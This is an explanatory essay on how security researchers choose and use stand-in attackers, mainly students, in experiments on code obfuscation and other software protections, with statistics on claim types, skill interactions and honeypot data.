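# Who should stand in for real attackers in security experiments: students, professionals or the public, and for how long

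## What an attack experiment is and how few there have been

In an attack experiment, researchers ask people to attack a system under controlled conditions, to learn how well a defence works or how attackers behave. The system can be a program, a computer network or an AI model. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) gave students the code of a small car-racing game and asked them to change it so that the car never runs out of fuel. Some students worked on readable code, while others worked on an obfuscated version, rewritten to be harder to understand without changing how the program behaves. In all, 74 students from three Italian universities and one British university took part in five such experiments, which included further tasks on the game and on a chat program of about the same size.

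The master's students were stand-in attackers, people whose attacks serve as evidence of what a real adversary would do. A game company would study their attempts to cheat at a racing game mainly to learn about players who would cheat for real. The game was the target, and the version of the defence that each student faced was the treatment. The experiment tested two forms of obfuscation. Identifier renaming replaces the names in the code with random ones, so that an attacker can no longer search for a word like "fuel". Opaque predicates add false forks, where the program tests a condition whose result the protector knows in advance but a reader would struggle to work out. One branch holds the real code, and the other holds a faulty imitation that never runs.

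Ceccato and colleagues recorded three outcomes. Success was a matter of yes or no: they ran test cases on the altered game, and the attack counted if the tests passed. For time, students wrote down when they started and stopped each task, and the analysis of times kept only the tasks they had solved. The third outcome, which the researchers called efficiency, combines the other two into successes per minute. For a pair of tasks it is

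(C₁ + C₂) / (T₁ + T₂),

where C is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and T is the time spent in minutes. A student who solves one task in 10 minutes and fails the other after 15 scores 1/25, or 0.04 successes per minute. Ratios of this kind are still in use. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares AI agents with people, takes its human yardstick from an earlier study of 48 participants who were scored by points divided by solve time, a figure that separated self-described experts from novices.

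Such numbers are informative only if the obfuscation, and not something else, produced the difference between the groups. The name for this is internal validity. It fails if the better programmers happen to get the readable code, or if people improve with practice and everyone meets the obfuscated version last. The group had worked out a safeguard in an earlier trial with eight master's students. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Experimental Evaluation of Code Obfuscation Techniques*, formed four groups, spread students with high and low grades evenly across them, and sent each group through two laboratory sessions:

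| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Car game, obfuscated | Car game, readable | Chat program, readable | Chat program, obfuscated |
| Session 2 | Chat program, readable | Chat program, obfuscated | Car game, obfuscated | Car game, readable |

Each student worked on two different programs, one readable and one obfuscated, so nobody could carry a solution over from the readable version of a program to the obfuscated one. Half the groups started with obfuscated code and half with readable code, so that improvement from practice would not favour either treatment. Teachers stayed in the room to prevent collaboration and did not tell the students which hypotheses were being tested.

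None of this helps with external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, targets and settings, and above all for real attackers. A study with faultless internal validity can still be of little use to a software company. Ceccato and colleagues, who had tested two kinds of obfuscation on two small programs, acknowledged in 2013 that "the expertise of students could be far from that of hackers".

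### Why software protection is the clearest test bed

Software protection has to deal with an attacker who already has the program, often because they bought it, whereas encryption and firewalls keep outsiders away from a system. In what researchers call the man-at-the-end model, the attacker has the program as the vendor distributed it and fully controls the machine it runs on. They can stop the program at any instant, read its memory, alter it and start again. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025) lists debuggers, emulators, custom operating systems and disassemblers, which turn machine code back into readable instructions, among the usual tools. Most of the attack is normally reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its distributed form.

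This makes experiments easier to set up, because a student can receive the same file as a pirate, on an ordinary computer, and be in essentially the same position. Experiments on network attacks need far more equipment. For the datasets in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), 19 or 20 skilled attackers per experiment worked for two eight-hour days inside a simulated company network, which first had to be built and fitted with sensors.

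The other reason is that a protector can only hope to make an attack cost more than it brings in. There is a theorem that no method can turn every program into a form that reveals nothing beyond what one learns by running it. The theorem does not rule out that a particular program might be safe, but *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) states that in practice the man at the end always succeeds, given enough time and resources. Malware authors also protect their code to delay analysts, so that the malware has time to make a profit.

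The strength of a protection is the effort an attacker needs to break it, and vendors sometimes need that effort as a number. For instance, a company that regularly replaces the code on its customers' machines has to know roughly how long an attacker would need to break each version in order to decide how often to replace it.

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate the effort an attack takes without testing people. In 1997 the computer scientists Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed taking a measure of a program's complexity, such as its length or the number of paths through it, and dividing its value after obfuscation by its value before. They recognised that anyone can raise this ratio without confusing a reader, by adding code that is obviously dead. De Sutter takes this as an admission that such measures cannot be used for obfuscated code as they stand. In the car game,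 opaque predicates tripled the length of the code and renaming left it unchanged, yet Ceccato and colleagues concluded that renaming was the greater obstacle to their students. Their 2008 paper also cites a study of ten students attacking compiled programs, in which success was associated with experience but showed no correlation with two standard complexity measures.

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) showed 50 undergraduates short functions and asked what each would output. The students were right 40.5 per cent of the time on plain code and 31.1 per cent on code with both renaming and a scrambled order of execution. Between these two levels, supposedly stronger obfuscation did not always make the code harder to understand. In Python, some renamed versions were no harder than the original, and occasionally easier. This was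 a comprehension test rather than an attack experiment, because the participants had no tools and nothing to break. The results still add to the evidence against judging how hard code is for people to understand by the transformations applied to it.

### Counting the experiments

Researchers rarely test software protections on people, though such tests should be routine if effort is the measure of strength and formulas are poor substitutes for people. De Sutter and colleagues began with 1,491 publications and analysed 571 of them in depth, all on obfuscation or ways of defeating it. Of the 495 that implemented a protection, 245 measured its overhead, such as the effect on program size or running speed. A quarter (125) did not measure strength, and only 24 gave any figure for human effort or success.

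The survey also has a separate list of 21 papers that evaluated how people performed at protecting or attacking software (a summary count elsewhere in the survey is 20). The list slightly overstates the amount of evidence, since some experiments appear in more than one paper and one had a single participant. The survey suggests that many researchers find the strength of a protection too complicated or too slow to measure, whereas anyone can time a program. It also calls it understandable that few groups can pay professionals for several days.

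By their count, three of the experiments involved professional experts in software protection. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this literature again and found that in one of the three, the researchers had carried out the attacks themselves. Another did not make clear how many of its participants were professionals, and it gave them source code, which a real attacker would first have to reconstruct. The remaining experiment is the only one in which professional penetration testers, people paid to attack a system with its owner's permission, worked on protected software in the compiled form that customers receive, had enough time to use their full skills, and had their methods described in a published account. Several of the researchers who wrote the review had helped to run that experiment, so they know it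 first-hand but also have some stake in its reputation.

Zhang and colleagues cast their own net differently. They kept 19 of the survey's 21 papers, dropping two in which people did something other than reverse engineering. A database search added nine papers and a trawl through later citations eight more. The resulting 36 papers described 31 distinct studies:

- 13 experiments in which bachelor's or master's students took part, some of them alongside more experienced people
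- 9 experiments without such students
- 3 experiments whose descriptions of the participants were too vague to classify
- 6 surveys or interviews with professionals, who answered questions about their work and attacked nothing the researchers had set

That makes 25 experiments in about two decades, and not all of them tested a defence. Some compared analysis tools or observed how people reverse engineer malware or programs with no added protection. Only 14 of the 31 studies aimed to assess how strong a protection was. Nine of those 14 relied at least partly on bachelor's or master's students, and four used the same target, a car game of 1,215 lines. Much of what researchers know about how well obfuscation resists human attackers therefore comes from a few classes of students and that one game.

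Researchers seem to have used students mostly because they were nearby. In at least 10 of the 13 studies, the researchers recruited at their own institution; the other three reports do not make clear where the students came from. The researchers did not argue in any of the 13 studies that students had an advantage over other participants, and in most they did not discuss the disadvantages either. Convenience is a respectable reason when the alternative is no experiment, but it does not address who would best represent the attacker.

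The two reviews' counts should not be added together or directly compared. The survey counts papers on obfuscation and related ways of keeping a program's contents secret. It leaves out work concerned only with preventing changes to a program, and it found recent papers largely by the word "obfuscation" in their titles. The later review counts studies, including interviews, from any year, and also covers malware analysis and unprotected programs. The reviews share two authors, Bjorn De Sutter and Bart Coppens of Ghent University, and the second grew out of the first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither covers attack experiments on computer networks, so the total for all security research is higher than either figure.

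There is little sign that habits are changing. *ShieldedCode* (2026), a paper on a new protection for compiled programs, used 12 graduate students in computer security as attackers and added three professional reverse engineers for validation. They attacked 20 separate functions, with at most 45 minutes for each. This is more human testing than many papers on new protections offer, but it is still very different from an attack on a commercial product by someone who has weeks to work and expects to make money from it.

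In their discussion of human subjects, De Sutter and colleagues leave open whether we can learn anything about real attacks from short experiments with non-experts and toy programs that lack the several layers of protection found in commercial products. No single experiment will settle that. How much the doubt applies to a given study depends on four choices its designers make: what claim the experiment is meant to support, who attacks, what they attack and how much time they get. The designers have to choose the claim first, because a student may be a fair stand-in for a teenager who attacks software over a weekend but a very poor one for a piracy business.

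## Deciding which attacker and which claim the experiment is about

Suppose a software company wants to test two protections, A and B, on people. It might want to find out whether B takes attackers more effort to break than A, which is a comparative claim. It might want to promise its customers that B will resist attack for 30 days, which is an absolute claim. It might only need to know whether anyone can break B at all, which is an existence claim. Or it might want to understand how attackers choose their methods and what they switch to when one fails, which is a behavioural claim. Twenty students might be good enough for testing one of these claims but useless for testing another.

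For a comparative claim, the people who face A have to resemble the people who face B, and this matters more than how skilled either group is. Some researchers use this argument to defend studying students. According to a review by Zhang and colleagues, Viticchié and colleagues, who had students attack small C programs in 2016, expected students of similar expertise to give comparative results as valid as those from hackers of similar expertise. Similar expertise makes the comparison fair, but it does not guarantee that hackers would find the same difference, which depends on a further condition.

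An absolute claim requires much more of the participants. To support a promise of 30 days, they need the skill, tools and motivation of the strongest attackers the company expects, as well as the full 30 days. If students fail to break B in an afternoon, the company has learned almost nothing about what a piracy group could do in a month. But if even one student succeeds, that refutes the promise, since stronger attackers could presumably do the same.

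One verified success is enough for an existence claim, so the participants need not be typical of any group. It is best to recruit very able people with different backgrounds and let them use whatever methods they like. Researchers still have to check that the attack did not depend on a mistake in setting up the target. If every participant fails, that also proves little about whether someone else could succeed. Suppose each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking B, independently of the others. All 20 participants would then fail in 82 per cent of experiments, yet there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 real attackers would succeed.

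Claims about how attackers behave require participants who have the same options as real attackers, including the freedom to change their approach or give up. For example, someone who knows only one debugger cannot show how a professional chooses among five. Researchers also have to record what participants do during the attack, not only whether and when they succeed. Studies often aim to understand behaviour, and 15 of the 31 that Zhang and colleagues reviewed set out to learn about reverse engineers' strategies.

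### When a comparison carries over to stronger attackers

If students need 2 hours on average to break A and 4 hours to break B, and experts are four times as fast on both, then B doubles the time for either group. A researcher who tested only students would be right that B also doubles the time for experts. But if the experts own a tool that defeats B in 0.1 hours, they break B faster than A, which takes them 0.5 hours, and the researcher would be wrong about them.

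| | Time on A | Time on B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 |
| Experts | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 |
| Experts with the tool | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.2 |

Experts with the tool break B five times faster than they break A, so a company that chose B because of the student experiment would have weaker protection against its most dangerous attackers.

This is an interaction between skill and treatment, which means that a defence has a different effect on skilled and unskilled attackers. One way to measure it is to divide the experts' ratio by the students' ratio. Without the tool this gives 2/2, or 1, so there is no interaction. With the tool it gives 0.2/2, or 0.1. If T stands for the average time, the students' ratio carries over to experts when

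T(experts, B) / T(experts, A) = T(students, B) / T(students, A).

The ratio between the students' times on the two defences applies to experts only if experts are faster by the same factor on both. Even then, the company cannot use the students' two extra hours on B as its estimate of the delay, because B takes experts only half an hour longer than A. If the company only needs to know which defence is stronger, it is enough that experts find B harder than A, by whatever factor.

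How plausible this is depends on why B takes longer. If B simply gives everyone more code to read, experts may well be faster at it by about the same factor as at everything else. The risk is greater when a defence blocks one particular way of working. Identifier renaming, for example, may hardly affect an attacker who finds the right place by watching the program's memory as it runs. A defence that takes patience to undo by hand but follows a fixed pattern is also risky to rely on, because somebody can automate the work. Once an expert publishes a tool that defeats B, students can download it, and the earlier results no longer hold even for students. Only experiments that include both groups can measure the interaction, and there have been few.

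### When the fastest attacker matters more than the average one

These comparisons use average times, but sometimes the first attacker to succeed matters more than the average one. If a pirate removes the copy protection from a game, everyone else can download the result without breaking anything. Something similar happens with connected devices such as routers and cameras. Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, explains that attackers can easily scan the internet for devices with a known weakness, so a single attack, even a trivial one, can affect millions of them.

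It can come long before the average attacker succeeds. Assume that solving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 hours. This means that an attacker who has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next hour, however long they have been working. The chance that one attacker is still unsuccessful after t hours is e^(−t/40). If 20 attackers work independently, the chance that all of them are still unsuccessful is

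(e^(−t/40))^20 = e^(−t/2).

The fastest attacker's time also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 2 hours, but any given attacker has a 95 per cent chance of still being at work after 2 hours.

The answer depends strongly on the distribution at very short times. With 2,000 independent attackers, the same formula gives 72 seconds, which is hardly enough time to open the program, so the exponential cannot be right for times that short. Suppose instead that every attack on A takes at least 10 hours, followed by an exponential wait with a mean of 30 hours. The mean is still 40 hours, but the expected time for the fastest of 20 attackers is now 10 + 30/20, or 11.5 hours. If times on B are purely exponential with a mean of 60 hours, the expected time for the fastest of 20 is only 3 hours. A would then protect the game for longer, even though B takes longer to break on average. We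 need data on real solving times to know which distribution applies.

The calculation also assumes that each attacker's progress is independent of the others'. People who learned from the same tutorial may well get stuck in the same place. If the 20 attackers form five groups, and everyone within a group would succeed at the same moment, the expected time to the first success is 8 hours, the same as for five independent attackers. If all 20 would succeed together, it is 40 hours. Attackers who divide the work could instead be faster than the formula predicts.

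Real attackers often do not act independently. Vetterl set up decoy servers that rejected the first 150 to 200 passwords an intruder tried and then accepted the next one. On 154 of 410 servers, the accepted password began with the digit 1 or the letter a, which suggests that many intruders were working through similar, alphabetically sorted lists. In *Picky Attackers*, Barron and Nikiforakis (2017) report that on decoy servers with a fixed password, 40.6 per cent of the internet addresses that got in had made no more than five wrong guesses, though the password was one of about a thousand popular ones. The intruders behind those addresses had probably obtained it from another machine of their own or from someone else. A designer who wants to estimate the first success therefore has to consider how many separate sources of attacks there are, which may be far fewer than the number of attackers.

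According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who ran the car-game experiments treated the fastest attacks they observed as a worst case and argued that many hackers are not very different from the best students. They gave no data for this argument. The fastest of 74 students is a better guide to the worst case than the average student, but a popular game may attract far more than 74 attackers, some with better tools. The average is still the right measure when every victim takes fresh work, for example if each customer has a differently protected copy and breaking one does not help with the next.

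### What researchers know about real attackers

Researchers need some idea of which attacker they want to represent before they can choose a good stand-in, and "hacker" is too broad. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) distinguish mass attackers, who go after large numbers of possibly low-value targets, from highly specialised groups that pick a few valuable ones. Allodi and colleagues propose that mass attackers avoid work, whereas much security advice assumes an attacker who will eventually use every weakness available.

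Their argument starts from the cost of an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular weakness. It is expensive to develop and cheap to keep using, but it loses value as people update their machines. In the model, the number of machines still open to attack after time t is

N θ e^(−λt),

where N is the total number of machines, θ is the share that had the weakness to begin with, and λ is the rate at which owners repair it. An attacker keeps using the old exploit until it earns so little that paying for a new one becomes worthwhile. The model therefore predicts long periods in which attackers change nothing.

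Allodi and colleagues tested this on attack records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. When they compared attacks 1,000 days apart, the later attack used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. Attackers mostly kept to one exploit for each version of a program and favoured weaknesses that were easy to exploit, although the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception was a pair of weaknesses in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was essentially the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it would have taken almost no effort to make.

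The records include only attacks that Symantec's products detected, and they do not show who carried out each attack. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as very few people being able to write exploits, or attackers having trouble finding suppliers. They consider a shortage of exploit writers unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets. The data were extracted in July 2013, long before attackers could ask an AI model to write code. If AI has made exploits much easier to write, attackers may now replace them sooner.

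If mass attackers avoid work, most attack experiments misrepresent them. Participants are given one target and a reason to keep attacking it, whereas a mass attacker who meets resistance can move on to another victim. A defence that delays a student by an hour might make a mass attacker abandon the target. A student who has to keep trying is probably closer to a specialised group that wants one particular target, but only in persistence.

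The kind of skill a stand-in needs is less clear. Moneva, Ruiter and Meinsma (2024), in *Criminal expertise and hacking efficiency*, gave 69 students of computer security and software engineering one hour to deface a website with three planted weaknesses, including a very short administrator password. The students received a €10 gift card, or €20 if they succeeded. Only one did, so the researchers could not compare solving times. They instead measured each student's path through seven phases of an attack, from gathering information to altering the site. Students scored higher if they reached more phases, repeated fewer of them and moved forward more often than back.

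Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a ten-question IT test were, on average, 0.44 standard deviations more efficient. The quarter of students who reported hacking something without permission in the past year were also somewhat more efficient (0.19), but this difference was not statistically significant.

There is only weak evidence that researchers should select stand-ins with a skills test instead of asking about experience. A study of 69 people can easily miss a small effect. Two instructors sorted the students' keystrokes into phases and hardly agreed with each other (0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a third expert had to settle the differences. The score is also based on the assumption that going through the phases in order is the most efficient way to attack, and Moneva and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for that. The students could not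 choose their target and did not have to cover their tracks, both of which are likely to matter to an experienced criminal.

A newer source of evidence is what attackers ask AI models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The attackers' technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The clearest sign of a high-risk attacker was using the model to move between machines inside a network, which only 54 of the 832 accounts did.

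This does not show that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones, because the score measures how worrying the activity was, not whether the attack would work. The sample also includes only people whom one company caught and had enough detail about, so it misses attackers who escaped notice, used another company's model or used no AI. Still, a designer who wants to represent attackers of this kind should not assume that technical skill alone separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

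### What honeypots record

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers leave open to attack so they can record whoever breaks in. The intruders are real attackers rather than stand-ins, and researchers can run experiments on them by changing the decoy. Barron and Nikiforakis operated 102 decoy servers over four months, varying their location, how hard they were to enter and what files they contained. Human intruders ran more commands when the files and folders looked realistic, while automated programs behaved the same whatever they found.

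There were very few humans, however. Barron and Nikiforakis identified them by their typing, for example if they corrected mistakes or paused irregularly between keys. The method of entry made a great difference to how many they caught:

| How intruders could get in | Successful log-ins | Human sessions | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any password, within three tries | 210,848 | 434 | 0.2% |
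| One fixed, fairly popular password | 1,383 | 40 | 2.9% |
| Log-in details leaked on forums and paste sites | 93 | 42 | 45% |

*A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021) describes the same tactic of leaking log-in details to attract people, combined with blocking addresses after too many failed log-ins to keep programs out. This works, but it also affects which people end up in the sample, much as recruiting at a university does. Someone who tries stolen passwords from a public website may differ a lot from someone who has chosen a company to attack.

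Researchers can draw false conclusions if they mistake programs for people. In 2014 Maimon and colleagues reported that intruders left sooner if a server showed them a warning about monitoring and prosecution. Vetterl repeated the experiment for a year on the same university network and added servers that displayed meaningless filler text of the same length. Neither text significantly shortened the intrusions. Of 3,795 sessions, 3,619 involved no typing, and the other 176 came from only 25 internet addresses. Vetterl concluded that warnings have no deterrent effect, but hardly any people saw them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would deter a person.

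In a second year-long study, Vetterl asked everyone who logged in to the servers with a valid password to type the digit 5 before continuing. Of 78,493 such log-ins, 99 passed this test. Some people may have left because the request seemed odd, so more than 99 of the log-ins could have been by people. Vetterl then invited those who passed to complete a survey about their background and motives. Four opened the survey, but none finished it.

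People who get into a honeypot often do little there. In *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022), sessions with human activity averaged 6.39 commands, and the longest had 22. That may be enough to see what intruders look for first, but not how someone would spend two weeks inside a company's network. Honeypots probably also reveal least about the attackers a designer fears most, because skilled attackers may recognise and avoid them. Many honeypots only imitate a real server, and Vetterl found that a single packet sent after connecting was enough to recognise common types. This method located 7,605 of them on the internet.

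Honeypots are better suited to counting visitors and detecting new kinds of visitor. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added tests to detect AI agents to a decoy server and found eight possible agents among 8,130,731 hacking attempts in about three months. The count dates from January 2025 at the latest, so it is mainly useful as an early baseline.

A honeypot can be better than any stand-in for learning who attacks an exposed server, what they try first and how soon they give up. In *Picky Attackers*, only 6.25 per cent of attackers kept guessing long enough to find a fairly popular password. Participants paid to continue could not have shown this. But when an intruder leaves, researchers cannot tell whether the defence stopped them, they lost interest or they recognised the decoy. Researchers also do not know how skilled the intruder was or how much work went into the attack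 beforehand. This makes it hard to compare how much effort it takes to break two different defences. A decoy that survives for 30 days may not have attracted anyone capable of breaking it.

Honeypots are even less useful for software protection, because the attack happens on the attacker's own computer. The vendor may learn of it only when a cracked copy appears, and has no record of how long it took. Researchers who want to measure that effort have to find people who will attack the program under observation, or at least report how they did it.

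## Students as stand-in attackers

Students are close at hand and cost much less than professionals, and one course can supply dozens of people with similar training. Zhang and colleagues write that software-engineering researchers also value students because they tend to follow instructions more closely and are more motivated if the experiment teaches them something.

The most explicit defence of using students is in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (2017), by Viticchié, Regano and colleagues at Politecnico di Torino. They concede that "students are probably not the best choice to model real subjects", but they compared students only with other students of similar expertise, which keeps the comparison fair even if the obfuscation might slow hackers by a different factor. They also expect the best students to solve problems about as well as hackers. Ceccato and colleagues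 made a similar claim about the best students without data to support it. They also made the more practical argument that "hackers are not easily available and the only pragmatic possibility is resorting to students".

Students on the same course can differ a lot in skill, but a fair comparison only requires the groups to be equally skilled on average. When the Turin group later tested 87 master's students on the programming language C, it found that their skills varied after all, although the stronger students happened to be spread evenly across the treatments. Researchers could ensure an even spread in advance by using grades or a skills test, but according to Zhang and colleagues, most of those who experimented on students did not.

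### What the main student experiments found

In the five experiments by Ceccato and colleagues, each session lasted two hours and had four tasks. Two were questions about the code, such as how wide the entrance to the refuelling area is, and the other two were attacks. In the car game, students had to let the car take a shortcut across the middle of the track and stop it from using fuel. In the chat program, they had to send messages to a room they had not entered and give every message the same false time. They solved this many of the attack tasks:

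| Students | Readable code | Renamed identifiers | Opaque predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's students, Trento | 15 of 18 (83%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | |
| 22 PhD students, Turin | 33 of 38 (87%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | |
| 16 master's students, Sannio | 21 of 32 (66%) | | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| 13 master's students, Trento | | 6 of 8 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| 13 bachelor's students, London | | 0 of 17 (0%) | 2 of 21 (10%) |

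Renaming significantly reduced the success rate in both experiments that compared it with readable code. Opaque predicates did not reduce the success rate at all, although successful attacks took 8.6 minutes on average instead of 5.6.

Ceccato and colleagues therefore recommend renaming over opaque predicates. However, the two experiments that compared these obfuscations directly found no significant difference in the attack tasks. The master's students did equally well with both, and the bachelor's students solved almost nothing with either, which mainly suggests the tasks were too hard for them. The bachelor's students took longer to answer questions about renamed code correctly (an average of 33 minutes, versus 18 for opaque predicates). But most of the evidence that renaming is the stronger obstacle comes from comparing separate groups of students at different universities.

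Renaming might work better because it removes the names an attacker would search for. Students who worked on renamed code reported that finding the right place was the hard part. False forks do not hide it nearly as well, and an attacker can run the program to see which branches it takes.

The students also faced a weakened version of opaque predicates. The available tools insert the predicates into compiled programs, which causes decompilers to fail when they try to turn those programs back into source code. The researchers inserted the predicates into the source code instead, so that the students would have something they could read. A real attacker might first have to deal with a broken decompiler, so we cannot tell from the experiments which of the two obfuscations is stronger in a commercial product.

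The Turin group tested an obfuscation that hides data by packing several variables into one large number. The values 3 and 5, for example, become 21,474,836,483, which is 3 + 5 × 2³². When the program needs one of the original values, it extracts that value's binary digits from the large number. Fifteen students, 14 of them master's students, attacked two small lottery programs, one readable and one obfuscated, with 105 minutes for each. In one program they had to find the winning numbers hidden in the code, and in the other they had to make the lottery draw only numbers from 1 to 20.

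Viticchié and colleagues report that the obfuscation cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time about sixfold in both programs. This figure averages only the students who succeeded, which biases it. Only one of seven succeeded on the obfuscated version of the harder program. If we count failed attempts as zero, the reduction is about ninefold for the easier program and eighteenfold for the harder one. The success rate fell from 9 of 13 attempts to 6 of 14, but the difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

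In the later, larger experiment, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2019, *Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs*) gave 87 master's students two hours to cheat at a simple space game by making the ship move twice as far with each key press. The defence was code splitting, which moves sensitive pieces of a program to a server that the attacker cannot inspect. An attacker can still interfere with what the program sends to the server or gets back, such as by adding 1 to the ship's position. One version of the game moved a single block of 28 statements to the server, and another moved eight pieces of one or two statements each.

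| Version of the game | Students who succeeded | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 25 of 28 (89%) | 94 minutes |
| One larger block on the server | 20 of 30 (67%) | 93 minutes |
| Eight small pieces on the server | 15 of 29 (52%) | 99 minutes |

Both protected versions had a significantly lower success rate than the unprotected game. The times did not differ significantly, because students tended to use all the time they had on every version. The researchers also conclude that the small pieces protect better than the larger block, and suggest that this is because the program then has to communicate with the server at 17 points in the code instead of 5. That conclusion is less certain, because with about 30 students in each group, a difference between 67 and 52 per cent could easily be due to chance.

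Students also attacked the protected game differently. On the unprotected version, 54 per cent edited the function that moves the ship. With either form of splitting, about half left that function alone and changed the code around it, for instance by calling it twice. If professionals would respond the same way, a company could use this result to decide which parts of the program to protect next.

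Experiments with students seem able to show that a protection has some effect on student attackers, provided there are enough students and the tasks are neither trivial nor impossible. They are less reliable for ranking two protections that both work, which is often what a company wants to know.

### What experts know and students usually do not

All of these students worked on source code. Those in the two Turin experiments had not taken a course on reverse engineering or tampering with software. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and identified six competencies that expert reverse engineers have and students usually lack or have to a lesser degree.

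1. Experts can read low-level code. A programmer might write `state = (value == 0 ? 9 : 4)`, which sets the state to 9 if the value is zero and to 4 otherwise. After compiling and decompiling, this can come back as something like `state = (-(value == 0) & 5) + 4`. If the value is zero, the comparison gives 1, and −1 in binary is a row of ones. Combining it with 5 leaves 5, and adding 4 gives 9. Experienced reverse engineers recognise such patterns immediately, but most students have to work them out.

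2. They know how protections work and what traces they leave. For instance, an expert might guess from an unusual number of operations that shift binary digits that someone has packed several variables into one, and then reuse an attack that worked on an earlier program.

3. They often specialise in one kind of application. People who cheat at games know that the program must store a player's gold or health somewhere in memory. Since the game also shows the number on the screen, they can search the memory for it.

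4. They know their tools well, including where those tools fail. A decompiler sometimes produces code that does something different from the real program. An expert expects this and corrects the output by hand, while a student may believe it.

5. They plan an attack as a series of guesses to test. One might start by reading the code without running it, because this is cheaper if the protection is weak, and switch to a debugger when it turns out to be strong.

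6. They know the environment in which the program runs, such as its file format and the operating system's functions. This helps malware analysts, for example, because malware uses system functions to check whether someone is analysing it.

The list describes what experts do but does not measure how much each competency contributes to their success. Only 6 of the 31 studies in the review provide any evidence about which competencies matter, and 4 of those produced it as a by-product. Several of the examples also come from one experiment in which the researchers sorted professionals' reports into categories of tools, obstacles and attack steps.

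Still, the list suggests why a treatment's effect might depend on the attacker's skill. For instance, a protection that makes decompilers produce wrong code could stop a student completely but delay an expert by only an afternoon.

There were signs of such differences even among the students in the car-game experiments. Most of the master's and bachelor's groups had trouble using the debugger, but the PhD students did not. The PhD students were also the only group that found the editor's renaming function more useful on code with meaningless names than on readable code. Once an attacker has worked out what a variable does, they can use this function to give it a meaningful name throughout the program. Less experienced students tended to keep the meaningless names, so an experiment with them alone would have missed a method that weakens the protection.

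### Whether skill changes the effect of obfuscation

In the car-game experiments, both master's and PhD students attacked readable and renamed code, which allows a rough check of whether results from less skilled students carry over to more skilled ones. The master's students solved 0.11 attack tasks per minute on readable code and 0.03 on renamed code, compared with 0.24 and 0.07 for the PhD students. Renaming made both groups less efficient by a factor of about 3.5, though the PhD students were more than twice as efficient on either version. A researcher who had tested only the master's students would have predicted the effect of renaming on the PhD students quite well.

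However, renaming increased the average time for a solved attack task by a factor of only 1.3 for the master's students (from 11.4 to 14.8 minutes), compared with 2.2 for the PhD students (from 4.5 to 9.9). These averages leave out everyone who failed. Renaming seems to have caused more of the master's students to fail, so their average may include mostly the strongest of them.

When Ceccato and colleagues tested for an interaction between experience and treatment across all five experiments, they did not find a significant one (p = 0.10 for attack tasks and 0.20 for questions about the code). This is weak evidence that there is none, because interactions are hard to detect. Suppose researchers divide N people equally into four groups, with more and less skilled people attacking protected and unprotected targets. They take the logarithm of each person's time, which turns ratios into differences,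 and find a standard deviation of σ within each group. The standard error of the protection's average effect is then

2σ / √N.

The interaction is the difference between the protection's effects on skilled and unskilled people. Each of these effects comes from only half the participants, so the standard error of the interaction is

√2 × 2σ / √(N/2) = 4σ / √N.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If 40 students are barely enough to show that a protection works, researchers would need 160 to show an equally large difference in how well it works against skilled and unskilled attackers. These experiments also measured experience only by the degree a student was working towards. Students at each level came from different universities, and only master's students compared opaque predicates with readable code.

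Ricca and the others had described their first two experiments differently in an earlier paper, *The effectiveness of source code obfuscation*, where they wrote that obfuscation can reduce the effect of attackers' skill and experience. This can be true even if renaming did not hurt skilled students more, because dividing everyone's efficiency by the same number also divides the gap between them. The PhD students' lead over the master's students shrank from 0.13 tasks per minute on readable code to 0.04 on renamed code, but the PhD students remained more than twice as efficient.

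The same ambiguity affects the best-known result on this question. In *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (2018), Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues asked 66 people, nearly all bachelor's or master's students, to find particular functions in the car game and the chat program. According to Zhang and colleagues, experienced programmers did considerably better than inexperienced ones on readable code, but the gap was much smaller on obfuscated code.

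If this is a gap in time, results from students would understate how much obfuscation slows experienced programmers. If experienced programmers needed 10 minutes on readable code and 40 on obfuscated code, while beginners needed 20 and 50, the gap would be 10 minutes in both cases, but obfuscation would slow the experienced group by a factor of 4 and the beginners by only 2.5. For the gap to shrink, the factors would have to differ even more. If it is a gap in tasks solved per minute, as with the PhD students, the factor could be the same for both groups. The smaller gap alone is therefore not enough to predict how a protection would affect more skilled attackers.

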